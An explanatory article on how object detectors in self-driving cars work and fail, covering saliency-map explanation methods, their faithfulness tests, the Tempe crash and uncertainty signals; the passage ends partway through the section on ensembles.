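# Explaining object detection in self-driving cars, with signals of uncertainty and abnormality

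## How object detectors work and how they fail

Object detection means finding the objects in an image or other sensor reading and identifying what kind of object each one is. In a self-driving car, a detector turns sensor data into a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles, which the planning software uses to steer and brake. Each entry in the list, called a detection, has a box around the object, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the sensors complement one another: cameras supply fine visual detail, LiDAR measures depth with laser pulses, and radar keeps working in rain, fog and poor light.

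Modern detectors are deep neural networks whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them. Training fits these weights to labelled examples, so an engineer cannot tell from the weights why the detector did or did not draw a box. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanation methods, which use a separate procedure to explain a trained detector's output. They have also built signals that accompany detections while the car drives. An uncertainty signal indicates how unsure the detector is of an object's class or position, and an abnormality signal should rise when the input is unusual for that detector.

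An ordinary street might contain a car in plain view ahead, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van that hides half her body, and, further on, a deer at the kerb. In this example, the detector outputs no box for the pedestrian. It was trained on vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but not on animals.

### From sensor data to boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) divides the detection process in a common family of camera detectors into four steps: extracting features, proposing regions, refining and classifying those regions, and removing duplicate detections.

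An object detector first extracts features from the image. Layers of small filters slide over the image and convert its pixels into feature maps, which are coarser grids of numbers that describe the visual patterns around each point. At this step, the detector has not yet located or classified any objects.

The detector then needs candidate regions. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a small network to propose them, called the region proposal network. It places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position of the feature map, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, so an image has about 21,600 anchors. The network computes a box adjustment and an objectness score for each anchor, and passes on only the top-scoring regions.

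Training the proposal network requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. An offset of 34 pixels brings the IoU just under 0.5, the usual minimum for a match.

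Ren and colleagues label an anchor as an object if its IoU with a human-drawn box exceeds 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every such box is below 0.3. The "objectness" score therefore measures whether an anchor contains one of the taught classes or background, which is narrower than the word suggests. If a deer appears in a training photograph and nobody drew a box around it, it becomes an example of background. A deer on the road may still get a high score because it resembles something in the taught classes, but the detector is not trained to do this.

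In the refining step, the box regressor shifts and resizes each region to fit the object more tightly, while a classifier scores the region for background and for each class the detector was trained on. Some versions of YOLO, a widely deployed family of fast detectors, multiply the class scores by objectness. The detector then discards any box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and the half-hidden pedestrian scores 0.25, the detector discards her box, and the planning software receives the same list it would if that patch of road were empty.

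Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) ranks the boxes of each class by confidence and deletes any box that overlaps a higher-ranked one too much, typically with an IoU above 0.5.

Some detectors vary this pattern. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, has no proposal network and passes every anchor to the classifier. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, its classifier receives 163,206 candidates, compared with 1,000 in Faster R-CNN. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built from convolutional filters still rely on NMS, but that YOLO26 learns to output a single box per object and can work without it. Transformer-based detectors descended from DETR also work without NMS. Removing NMS eliminates one way a detector can lose an object, but the classifier's scores remain as important as before.

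A LiDAR detector starts from a cloud of points in space. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares of 16 by 16 centimetres and groups the points above each square into a vertical pillar. About 97% of the pillars are empty. A small network condenses the points in each remaining pillar into a list of features and places the list at the pillar's position on the ground, which produces a "pseudo-image" seen from above. The remaining steps resemble those of a camera detector, with filters, anchors, class scores and NMS, but the boxes are three-dimensional and have a heading.

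The range and anchor sizes of such a detector limit what it can find. Lang and colleagues trained one network for cars, which covers the road up to about 70 metres ahead, and another for pedestrians and cyclists, which stops at 48 metres. Their pedestrian anchor is 0.6 metres wide, 0.8 metres long and 1.73 metres high. Neither network has an anchor with the proportions of a deer or a class for deer.

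### Where an object drops out

A detector finds an object only if every step succeeds. To see which steps fail, Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a benchmark of photographs with 80 labelled classes, at a confidence threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 10,464 of 36,335 objects (28.8%) and RetinaNet missed 11,869 (32.7%). For each miss, the researchers worked backwards through the stored candidates to find the component that lost the object.

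| What lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate region covered it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The regressor moved a good box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier scored it as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| NMS deleted the good box in favour of a badly placed one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The classifier causes most of the failures. Miller and colleagues also attribute the NMS failures to it, since they happen when the better box has the lower score. The largest row is encouraging for recovering lost objects, because in those cases a region had already covered the object. In Faster R-CNN, that region had also passed the objectness filter, so the detector contained evidence of the object that never reached the output. The half-hidden pedestrian may be such a case, but the output alone can't confirm this, because the pedestrian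 would also be missing if no region had ever been proposed.

These shares may not hold for self-driving cars, since they vary between datasets and none of the four datasets consists of road traffic. On images from robots exploring underground, mistaking objects for background accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. On images of household objects that a person turned in front of a robot, confusion between classes was the main cause of misses. The analysis also leaves out transformer-based detectors.

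Some missed detections originate in training. Jocher and colleagues point out that a common training procedure assigns anchor points to an object only if the points fall inside its labelled box. A very small object, such as a distant pedestrian, can fall between the points of the grid and contribute nothing to training. The YOLO26 training method guarantees that such objects are assigned some anchor points.

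### Four kinds of error

Judged only by its output, a detector can fail in four ways. It can miss an object or produce a false detection, which is a box that matches no real object. It can also assign the wrong class to a well-placed box, or misplace the box for an object it classifies correctly.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, defines these errors by IoU thresholds. A detection has the wrong class if its IoU with an object of another class is at least 0.5. It is misplaced if it has the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. It is a background error if its IoU with every labelled object is below 0.1. The toolkit has separate categories for boxes that are both misplaced and wrongly classed, and for duplicates, which count here as false detections. In the standard scoring, a misplaced box often counts as two errors, a false detection and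 a missed object, because the real object remains unmatched. Error counts therefore depend on the matching rule.

The type of error in a detector's output often doesn't show which part of the detector caused it. Miller and colleagues traced missed objects to their causes and compared the results with the TIDE error categories. Most of the misses categorized as misplaced boxes came from the classifier. The detector had produced a well-placed box, but the classifier scored it too low for it to be kept.

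If the test labels contain no animals, a detector that outputs nothing for the deer is scored as making no error, while one that draws a "cyclist" box around it is scored as making a false detection, even though the car needs to avoid the deer in both cases.

### Scoring a detector, and scoring a warning

Developers usually summarise a detector's performance in one number, mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a street holds ten pedestrians and the detector outputs eight pedestrian boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. COCO's version also averages over ten IoU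 requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. By that measure, Jocher and colleagues report scores out of 100 of 40.9 for their smallest model and 57.5 for their largest.

These calculations require people to have marked every object in the test images, work that Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues call labour-intensive even with current tools. A car in traffic has no such labels, and an average over thousands of images can't show whether the detector has missed an object in the current scene. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman therefore conclude that a car on the road can only estimate its detector's performance. A runtime monitor makes this estimate from the sensor data, the detector's internal values or output, or some mixture of these, and raises a warning when the output may be wrong. The warning might trigger a handover to a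 human driver or a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state.

Engineers score warnings with related measures, but "recall" has a different meaning here. A monitor's recall is the share of detection errors that trigger a warning, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases that trigger one. Suppose a detector errs in 50 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor warns in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 correct frames. The monitor's recall is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1, but 95 of its 135 warnings are false because correct frames far outnumber errors.

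Both figures depend on the threshold at which the monitor raises the alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence because the curve plots recall against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case. If two errors receive the values 0.9 and 0.6 and four correct cases receive 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the error ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so a signal with a good value can still give a driver a large number of false alarms.

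### The Tempe crash

Worry about false alarms shaped the behaviour of a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

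Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the LiDAR-based classification was "other", meaning an unknown object. It changed to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second. The software classified her as "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2, but never as "pedestrian".

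The changes mattered because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its class changed. Without that history, it repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label held for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid violent manoeuvres over false alarms, and the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

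The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, so it would be wrong to blame the death on a classifier. Uber later ran a simulation in which revised software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but this is the company's own result, and the revision also changed how the system predicted paths.

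In the Tempe crash, the system detected the pedestrian and tracked her for more than five seconds, but it misclassified her and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its classification of her kept changing, which was a sign of trouble that could be detected from the system's own data without human labels. A monitor watching for such changes could in principle have raised a warning several seconds earlier, but we can't tell from the crash record whether it would also have raised warnings about many harmless objects.

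### Three questions about one detection

An investigator who wants to know why the software produced any one of those labels needs an explanation, such as a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. The map might show that the bicycle's wheels led the software to choose the label "bicycle", but it would not show how close the software came to choosing "pedestrian".

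A detector's confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the detector is well calibrated, and many are not. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives two typical sources of uncertainty that come from the data: a distant object that returns only a few LiDAR points, and a camera image taken at night.

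How closely an input resembles the training data is a separate matter. Feng and colleagues give the example of a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained on European streets might receive a sharp image of one and still have no suitable class for it.

The answers to these questions differ across the objects in the street scene. The car in plain view should pose no difficulty on any of them. The deer may be clearly visible but unlike anything the detector was trained to find, and if a "cyclist" box appears around it, the confidence score may be high. The pedestrian has no box, so there is none to explain. A signal of unfamiliarity might well stay low for her, because she belongs to a class the detector has encountered thousands of times and the street is like many others.

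## Explaining a detection after it has been made

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow how they turn an input into an output. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) gives short decision trees and simple linear models as examples. A few such systems exist for narrow driving tasks. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) cites traffic-sign detectors that use logical rules learned from examples.

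Deep networks such as Faster R-CNN and YOLO are not interpretable by design, so their detections have to be explained post hoc. A decision tree is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the detector and can be clear and plausible yet wrong about what the detector relied on. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects what the detector relied on.

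Most post-hoc methods for detectors produce saliency maps. Black-box methods use only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can apply them to a supplier's detector without knowing its weights. White-box methods use the network's internal values and are usually much faster.

### Why methods for image classifiers fall short

Researchers first developed saliency maps for image classifiers, which output one list of class scores for a whole picture. To explain the label "dog", a saliency map shows which pixels raise the dog score.

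A detector may output twenty detections for one image, and each needs its own map. Each detection has both a box and a class, and the pixels that determine where the box ends may not be the ones that determine the class. Methods that alter the image and rerun the detector also have no fixed output to follow from one run to the next, because the candidate boxes shift, appear and disappear with every alteration.

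*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) tested LIME and RISE, two methods for explaining classifiers, on detectors. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image, and RISE hides random parts of the image. Both can be adapted to detectors, but they mainly explain the predicted class and cannot account for the position of the box.

### D-RISE: hiding random parts of the image

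*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced random masking for classifiers, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended it to detectors as D-RISE. D-RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how closely the detector's output still matches the original detection.

To make a mask, D-RISE starts with a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16 cells, and keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It enlarges the grid to slightly larger than the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and crops it at a random offset so the edges fall in different places each time. It then applies the mask to the image and runs the detector.

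The detector returns many candidate boxes for the masked image. D-RISE compares each candidate with the target, which is the detection to be explained, and computes a similarity score:

similarity = IoU × class agreement × objectness

Class agreement is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if they favour different classes. Objectness is the detector's score for whether the candidate contains an object of any class. D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that do not output it, including the version of Faster R-CNN in this study. The candidate's overall score is the product of the factors, so it is high only if every factor is high. The mask's weight is the highest overall score among the candidates.

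Finally, D-RISE multiplies each mask by its weight and adds up the results. A part of the image gets a high value if the detector still tends to make the same detection when that part is visible.

Take the car in plain view in the street scene, and divide the picture into the car's rear, its roof and the road beside it. Suppose three masks each hide one of these parts, with the following invented scores for the best candidate:

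| Hidden part | IoU | Class agreement | Objectness | Weight of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Rear | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Road | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Each part's value is the sum of the weights of the masks that left it visible. The rear gets 0.65 + 0.81 = 1.46, the roof gets 0.12 + 0.81 = 0.93, and the road gets 0.65 + 0.12 = 0.77, so the rear mattered most. Only the differences between these values are informative, because every part gains some weight whenever it is visible. The road's value, for example, is well above zero even though hiding the road made little difference.

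Random masks also produce chance differences between parts of the image, so D-RISE needs thousands of masks to average them out. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000, each requiring one run of the detector. On a data-centre graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image, because only the comparison with the target changes.

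The grid limits the detail of the map. On an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid covers 80 by 45 pixels, which may be larger than a distant pedestrian. A finer grid needs more masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues saw more speckles in their maps when they used a 30 by 30 grid.

Their maps often showed that the detector relied on things outside the bounding box. A tap helped it detect a sink, and ski poles helped it detect skis. A driving detector that had learned to rely on zebra crossings in the same way might do worse on a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere. An engineer could discover this reliance from maps of successful detections.

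### Gradient methods: Grad-CAM and ODAM

White-box methods can avoid these repeated runs by using gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one internal number changed slightly. One backward pass through the network can compute the gradients for all the numbers in a feature map.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method for explaining classifiers, averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) explains why this fails for detectors. Each weight applies everywhere in its feature map, so the result highlights every object of the class instead of only the one being explained.

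Suppose one feature map responds to heads and has the value 5 at each of two pedestrians, Anna and Ben. The gradient of Anna's class score with respect to this feature map is 0.4 at her position and 0 at Ben's. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.2 and gives both positions the value 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the heatmap for Anna's detection highlights Ben as strongly as Anna.

ODAM, Zhao and Chan's method, keeps a separate weight for each position. In the example, Anna's position gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 and Ben's gets 0. In general, the map for a detection is

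H = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ ∘ Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ holds the gradient at each position after some smoothing. The symbol ∘ means multiplication position by position, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

An ODAM map takes about 2 milliseconds to compute once the detector has run. D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image on the same detector. ODAM can also explain the class and each side of the box separately, because each has its own gradient. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the box depended mostly on the object's outer parts.

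The methods differ greatly in crowds. On CrowdHuman, a set of crowded photographs whose only class is "person", the highest point lay inside the right person's box in 95.5% of ODAM maps and 1.5% of D-RISE maps. Zhao and Chan attribute D-RISE's failure to the class agreement factor, which carries little information when there are few classes. A driving detector has more classes, but the result is still a reason to be careful with D-RISE maps of a busy pavement.

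### Search methods: Visual Precision Search and PhaseWin

A search method looks for the parts of the image that matter most, instead of sampling masks at random. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divides the image into about 100 patches that follow its visible edges, then ranks the patches.

Visual Precision Search scores a set of image patches by adding a clue score and a collaboration score. The clue score is the highest product of IoU and class confidence among the candidate boxes when only those patches are visible. The collaboration score is 1 minus the highest product when only those patches are hidden. For example, if the highest product is 0.56 with only the car's rear visible and 0.20 with only the rear hidden, the rear scores 0.56 + (1 − 0.20) = 1.36. A set therefore scores highly if it is enough for the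 detection and the detection fails without it.

The greedy search first tries every patch on its own and keeps the best. It then tries adding each remaining patch to those it has kept, again keeps the best, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. With 100 patches, this takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 trials. Each trial needs two detector runs, one for each score, so one explanation takes 10,100 runs.

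Chen and colleagues argue that the greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning a patch adds less to the score when more patches are already visible. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Visual Precision Search, show in *PhaseWin* that the combined score can't have this property except in a trivial case where patches never interact. The case for the greedy search therefore rests on its test results.

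PhaseWin is a faster version of the search. It tests all the patches once, keeps the best one, discards those that add very little, and sets aside the middling ones for later. It then retests only a small group of promising patches before starting the next round. In tests with Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, PhaseWin reduced the average number of runs from 10,100 to 2,853 with 100 patches, and from 2,549 to 537 with 50. The reduction was smaller with Florence-2, which generates boxes and labels as text, from 2,548 runs to 2,184 with 50 patches.

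### Removing points from a LiDAR scan

OccAM's Laser applies the masking idea to LiDAR point clouds. It removes some of the points, runs the detector again, and assigns more importance to points that help preserve the detection. Each altered cloud requires one detector run, so computation grows with the number of samples, as in D-RISE.

A camera method has to replace the pixels it hides with something, such as black or random values, whereas a LiDAR method can leave the space empty. Empty space is normal for a detector such as PointPillars, since most of its pillars are empty. But removing points makes an object sparser. A nearby car with most of its points removed may resemble a distant one, and the detector might miss it for that reason even if no particular point was important.

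### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map that neatly covers the car looks convincing even if the detector did not rely on those pixels. Deletion and insertion tests check the map against the detector's behaviour.

The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-ranked in the map, and records how the detection's score changes. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, so the area under the score curve should be small. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a faithful map should make the score rise quickly, giving a large area. For detectors, the score usually combines confidence with IoU, so a box in the wrong place does not count as a success.

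Suppose an insertion test adds the pixels in four equal steps. With one map, the score goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.69. With another, it goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.36. Both end at the same score because the full image is visible by then, but the first map has the larger area because it ranks the important pixels higher.

A weakness of these tests is that a half-deleted street is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop partly because the image is strange. Studies also fill the deleted areas and scale the scores differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

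A sanity check tests whether the map depends on what the detector has learned. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. Petsiuk and colleagues describe earlier work on classifiers in which maps from some widely accepted methods hardly changed after this replacement. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which picks out the outlines in an image without any training. D-RISE passed the check because its maps became unintelligible, though a map that passes could still be inaccurate.

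Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE in a case where they knew part of the right answer. They added a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, then trained a detector on those images. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes drew a false "fire hydrant" box on the background, and the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot as the cause.

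This experiment also shows a problem with the pointing game, a common test that counts a map as correct if its highest point lies on the object. If a detector relies on a dot, a tap or ski poles outside the object, a faithful map would fail the test. Zhao and Chan found a similar conflict when they trained a detector to produce more clearly separated maps for neighbouring objects. The maps located the objects better, but their insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7.

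### How the methods compare

Gu and colleagues tested most of these methods on objects that Grounding DINO had detected correctly in COCO photographs. Better methods score higher on insertion and lower on deletion.

| Method | Detector runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.244 | 0.153 |
| ODAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.310 | 0.052 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
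| PhaseWin, 50 patches | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 patches | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 patches | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |

The search methods have an advantage in the insertion and deletion tests because the score they maximise is close to what those tests measure. Comparing the number of runs per object also favours them when an image contains many objects, because D-RISE can explain all the detections with one set of 5,000 runs, whereas a search must start again for each object. With 100 patches, PhaseWin would need about 28,500 runs to explain ten objects.

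ODAM does much worse than D-RISE on insertion in this table, but it did better in Zhao and Chan's own tests, scoring 50.3 against 43.4 with FCOS, a conventional detector. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradient methods struggle with detectors like Grounding DINO because these detectors mix image and text features. A method that works well on one detector therefore may not work well on another.

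Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, propose a standard benchmark for such comparisons and try it on three methods. Besides D-RISE, they include D-CLOSE, which masks image segments at several scales and combines the results, and G-CAME, a gradient method that concentrates the map around the target object. They ran these methods on two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC. These are the results for YOLOX on COCO:

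| Measure | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Deletion | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.644 |
| Highest point on the object | 87.9% | 86.6% | 94.3% |
| Share of the map's total value inside the box | 35.5% | 18.5% | 67.2% |
| Time per explanation | 70.1 s | 98.7 s | 0.43 s |

D-CLOSE had the best difference between insertion and deletion in all four combinations of detector and dataset, although it led D-RISE by only 0.676 to 0.672 for YOLOX on PASCAL VOC. G-CAME was the fastest and placed its maps most accurately on the objects, but it had the lowest faithfulness in every combination. Its maps are well placed partly because it is designed to suppress anything far from the object, so it would tend to hide anything outside the box that the detector relied on.

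The paper describes its study as a toy experiment, and like the other comparisons above, the study used general photographs. Its results do not establish which method is most faithful on road scenes at night or in rain.

### Carrying a map from frame to frame

D-RISE needs 70 seconds to explain one image, and in that time a camera recording ten frames per second produces 700 frames. IncX, which Calderón-Peña and colleagues developed for driving, reduces the delay by reusing an earlier saliency map. It runs D-RISE on the first frame and tracks each object through later frames. When an object's box moves or changes size, IncX moves and rescales the saliency map to match.

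IncX then uses the map to find a sufficient explanation, a set of pixels that is enough for the detector to reproduce its original classification. It hides all pixels whose map values are below a threshold and runs the detector to check whether it still detects the object. A binary search that starts near the previous frame's threshold finds a suitable value in a few runs.

The researchers tested IncX on four driving datasets with three detectors, and compared it with D-RISE using 1,000 masks. IncX was more than 100 times faster in only one of the 12 combinations, where the time fell from 170.55 to 1.06 seconds, although the researchers describe it as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases. In the other combinations it was about 6 to 60 times faster, and its longest time was 38.84 seconds. Even 1.06 seconds spans about ten frames at ten frames per second, so "near real time" overstates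 its speed.

The maps resembled those D-RISE computed afresh for each frame, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.96. The sufficient explanations agreed less well. Their overlap, calculated like IoU, ranged from 0.33 to 0.71, so the two methods often selected noticeably different pixels. Insertion scores stayed within 5% of D-RISE's. Deletion scores were also mostly close, but for one detector on the nuScenes dataset the score rose from 0.030 to 0.118, almost four times worse.

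IncX assumes that objects are rigid and don't rotate, and that the map changes little between frames. A car driving straight ahead fits these assumptions better than a turning car or a walking pedestrian. The detector may also start relying on different pixels while IncX continues to move the old map. The check for a sufficient explanation partly guards against this because it runs the detector on the current frame. However, it shows only that the selected pixels are enough for the detection, not that the detector relies on them in the full image.

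### Explaining an object the detector missed

In the street scene, any of the camera methods can produce a map for the car in plain view. If the detector draws a "cyclist" box around the deer, they can also produce a map for that box, because the detection doesn't have to be correct. An engineer might learn from that map that the deer's legs led to the label.

A gradient method needs an output to start from, and the final list of detections contains none for the half-hidden pedestrian. An engineer with access to the detector's internals could retrieve the candidate box that the threshold removed and compute a gradient map for it, but would need to know which of the many discarded candidates to look for.

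D-RISE can work without the candidate if a person draws and labels a box around the pedestrian. It treats this box as the target, with an objectness of 1 and all the class probability on "pedestrian". Then, as usual, D-RISE finds the candidate that best matches the target for each masked image and uses their similarity as the weight of the mask.

Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the backpack's straps. They suggest that the detector had found useful features and probably lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features. An engineer might examine the thresholds in the first case and collect more training images in the second. However, the map alone doesn't show which step failed, and Miller and colleagues'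 analysis suggests that a low classifier score is a more common cause than non-maximum suppression.

A supplied box also makes it possible to look for parts of the image that prevent a detection. Chen and colleagues test whether a missed object can be recovered by showing the detector only the patches their search ranks highest. They count a success if the detector then outputs the right class above its normal confidence threshold, with an IoU above 0.5. In Gu and colleagues' tests on objects that Grounding DINO had missed, the success rates were:

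| Method | COCO | Rare classes in LVIS |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 18.7% |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 patches | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 44.4% | 24.7% |

LVIS is a benchmark with 1,203 classes, and its rare classes have at most ten images each. In the successful cases, hiding part of the picture was enough for the detector to find an object it had missed. The pedestrian's score, for example, might rise above the threshold when the van is hidden, which would suggest that the van contributed to the miss. The engineer would need to confirm this with other pictures, because the masking itself can change the score. More than half of the missed objects in COCO stayed undetected with every method.

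The deer is harder to investigate in this way. A person can draw a box around it, but the detector has no "deer" class to include in the target, so D-RISE could only show which parts of the image support one of the existing classes at that location. With a detector like Grounding DINO, the person could enter "deer" as text.

All of this depends on someone knowing that an object is there. An engineer reviewing a recorded drive or an investigator working after a crash can draw the missing box, but nobody can draw it in time to help a car in traffic.

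## Uncertainty about what an object is and where it is

A car can compute uncertainty signals while it drives, without a person to label the scene.

A detector can be uncertain about an object's class, its position, or both. LiDAR points may locate a slim upright object to within centimetres without showing whether it is a pedestrian or a post. A van sticking out from behind a lorry is clearly a van, but the detector has to estimate where its hidden end is. Feng and colleagues call uncertainty about the class "semantic" and uncertainty about the bounding box "spatial".

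### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Uncertainty also differs by origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as the few LiDAR points that return from a distant object, and better training can't add more points. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Many sets of weights would fit the training images about equally well, yet produce different outputs for a scene that those images hardly cover. Training on more images of such scenes reduces epistemic uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better sensor, a closer view or a lower speed.

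In theory, an engineer could measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the outputs of every possible set of weights, giving more influence to those that the training data make more plausible. Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods compare the outputs of a few networks.

For class labels, the comparison uses entropy, which measures how evenly a list of probabilities is spread:

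H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. When several networks process the same object, the entropy of their average output has two parts:

entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + disagreement

The average entropy shows how undecided each network is on its own, and engineers usually treat it as aleatoric. They treat the disagreement as epistemic. Suppose two networks choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist":

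| Outputs of the two networks | Average output | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average output is the same in both rows, so it can't distinguish them. In the top row, each network has fairly high confidence but their outputs conflict, which suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer. In the bottom row, both networks have low confidence, as they might for a blurred figure in the dark.

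The result depends on the choice of networks. If two networks trained on data from the same streets both give the deer a probability of 0.95 for "cyclist", the total entropy is only 0.29 bits and the disagreement is zero. Networks with the same gap in their training data can make the same mistake, so epistemic uncertainty can be low for an object absent from that data, although Feng and colleagues expect it to be high.

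Position uncertainty splits in a similar way, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose one network puts the rear of the car ahead at 20.0 metres and another at 20.6 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The average predicted variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The two positions are each 0.3 metres from their mean, which adds a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance of 0.13 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, and most of that variance comes from disagreement between the networks.

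### Dropout, ensembles and predicted variances

Dropout sampling runs a detector several times, using a slightly different network each time. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but dropout sampling leaves it on. Feng and colleagues say 10 to 50 runs are usual and consider this too slow for real-time critical systems. If a detector has no dropout layers, engineers also have to add them and retrain it.

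An ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different order. Five networks are often enough, but computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks.

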